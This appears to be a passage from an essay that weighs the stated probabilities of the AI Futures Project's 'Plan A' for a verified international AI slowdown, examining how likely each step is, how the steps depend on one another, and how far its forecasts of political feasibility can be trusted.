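If the three steps were independent and equally likely, the authors' range of 3% to 15% for all three would imply a chance of about 31% to 53% for each. That seems high for events that Kokotajlo calls unlikely.

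But the steps aren't independent. A government frightened enough to make a deal with China would already want to slow its companies down, and might accept openness in exchange for being able to check on the other side. If the deal had a 30% chance and each of the other two steps had a 70% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all three would be about 15%. The authors' odds are plausible if one shock could bring about all three steps, but too high if each step needs a separate political victory.

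Success after that would depend on further conditions. Bayesian Investor largely endorses the plan but gives only about a 70% chance that it would produce many AIs of roughly equal power, and about a 70% chance that reliable lie detectors would arrive in time. If these were independent, the chance of both would be about 49%. Lifland's 42% chance of a great future measures something different, but it doesn't look wildly optimistic by comparison.

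Each added detail lowers the chance that such a sequence will happen in full, yet people often find a detailed account more believable than a vague one. *AI 2040* gives names for institutions, dates for agreements and amounts for payments, and a reader who finds each chapter sensible may forget how many of them have to happen as described.

The authors have two good replies. Their odds are for a broad kind of plan (a verified slowdown with open research), and the story is only one example of it. They also ask critics to compare Plan A with other existing plans rather than with "some hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody has to make hard choices. In its launch post, the AI Futures Project calls the plan only "plausible enough to aim for".

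A plan with a 3% chance of adoption could be worth pursuing if it would greatly reduce the danger and people could raise its odds. But the odds of adoption are the least reliable of the three kinds of estimate. The group has a public record of forecasting AI progress, but that is weak evidence that it can predict what a future president will do. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that nobody really knows what will be politically feasible. He said people in Washington understand what is possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after a few years of rapid change in AI.

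Another problem is that Lifland's outcome odds assume the plans begin in early 2029. Kokotajlo testified to the Senate in September that there was about a 50% chance AI would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028, and the group's forecasts have since moved earlier. If AI automates research before a government starts Plan A, Lifland's 72% will no longer apply.
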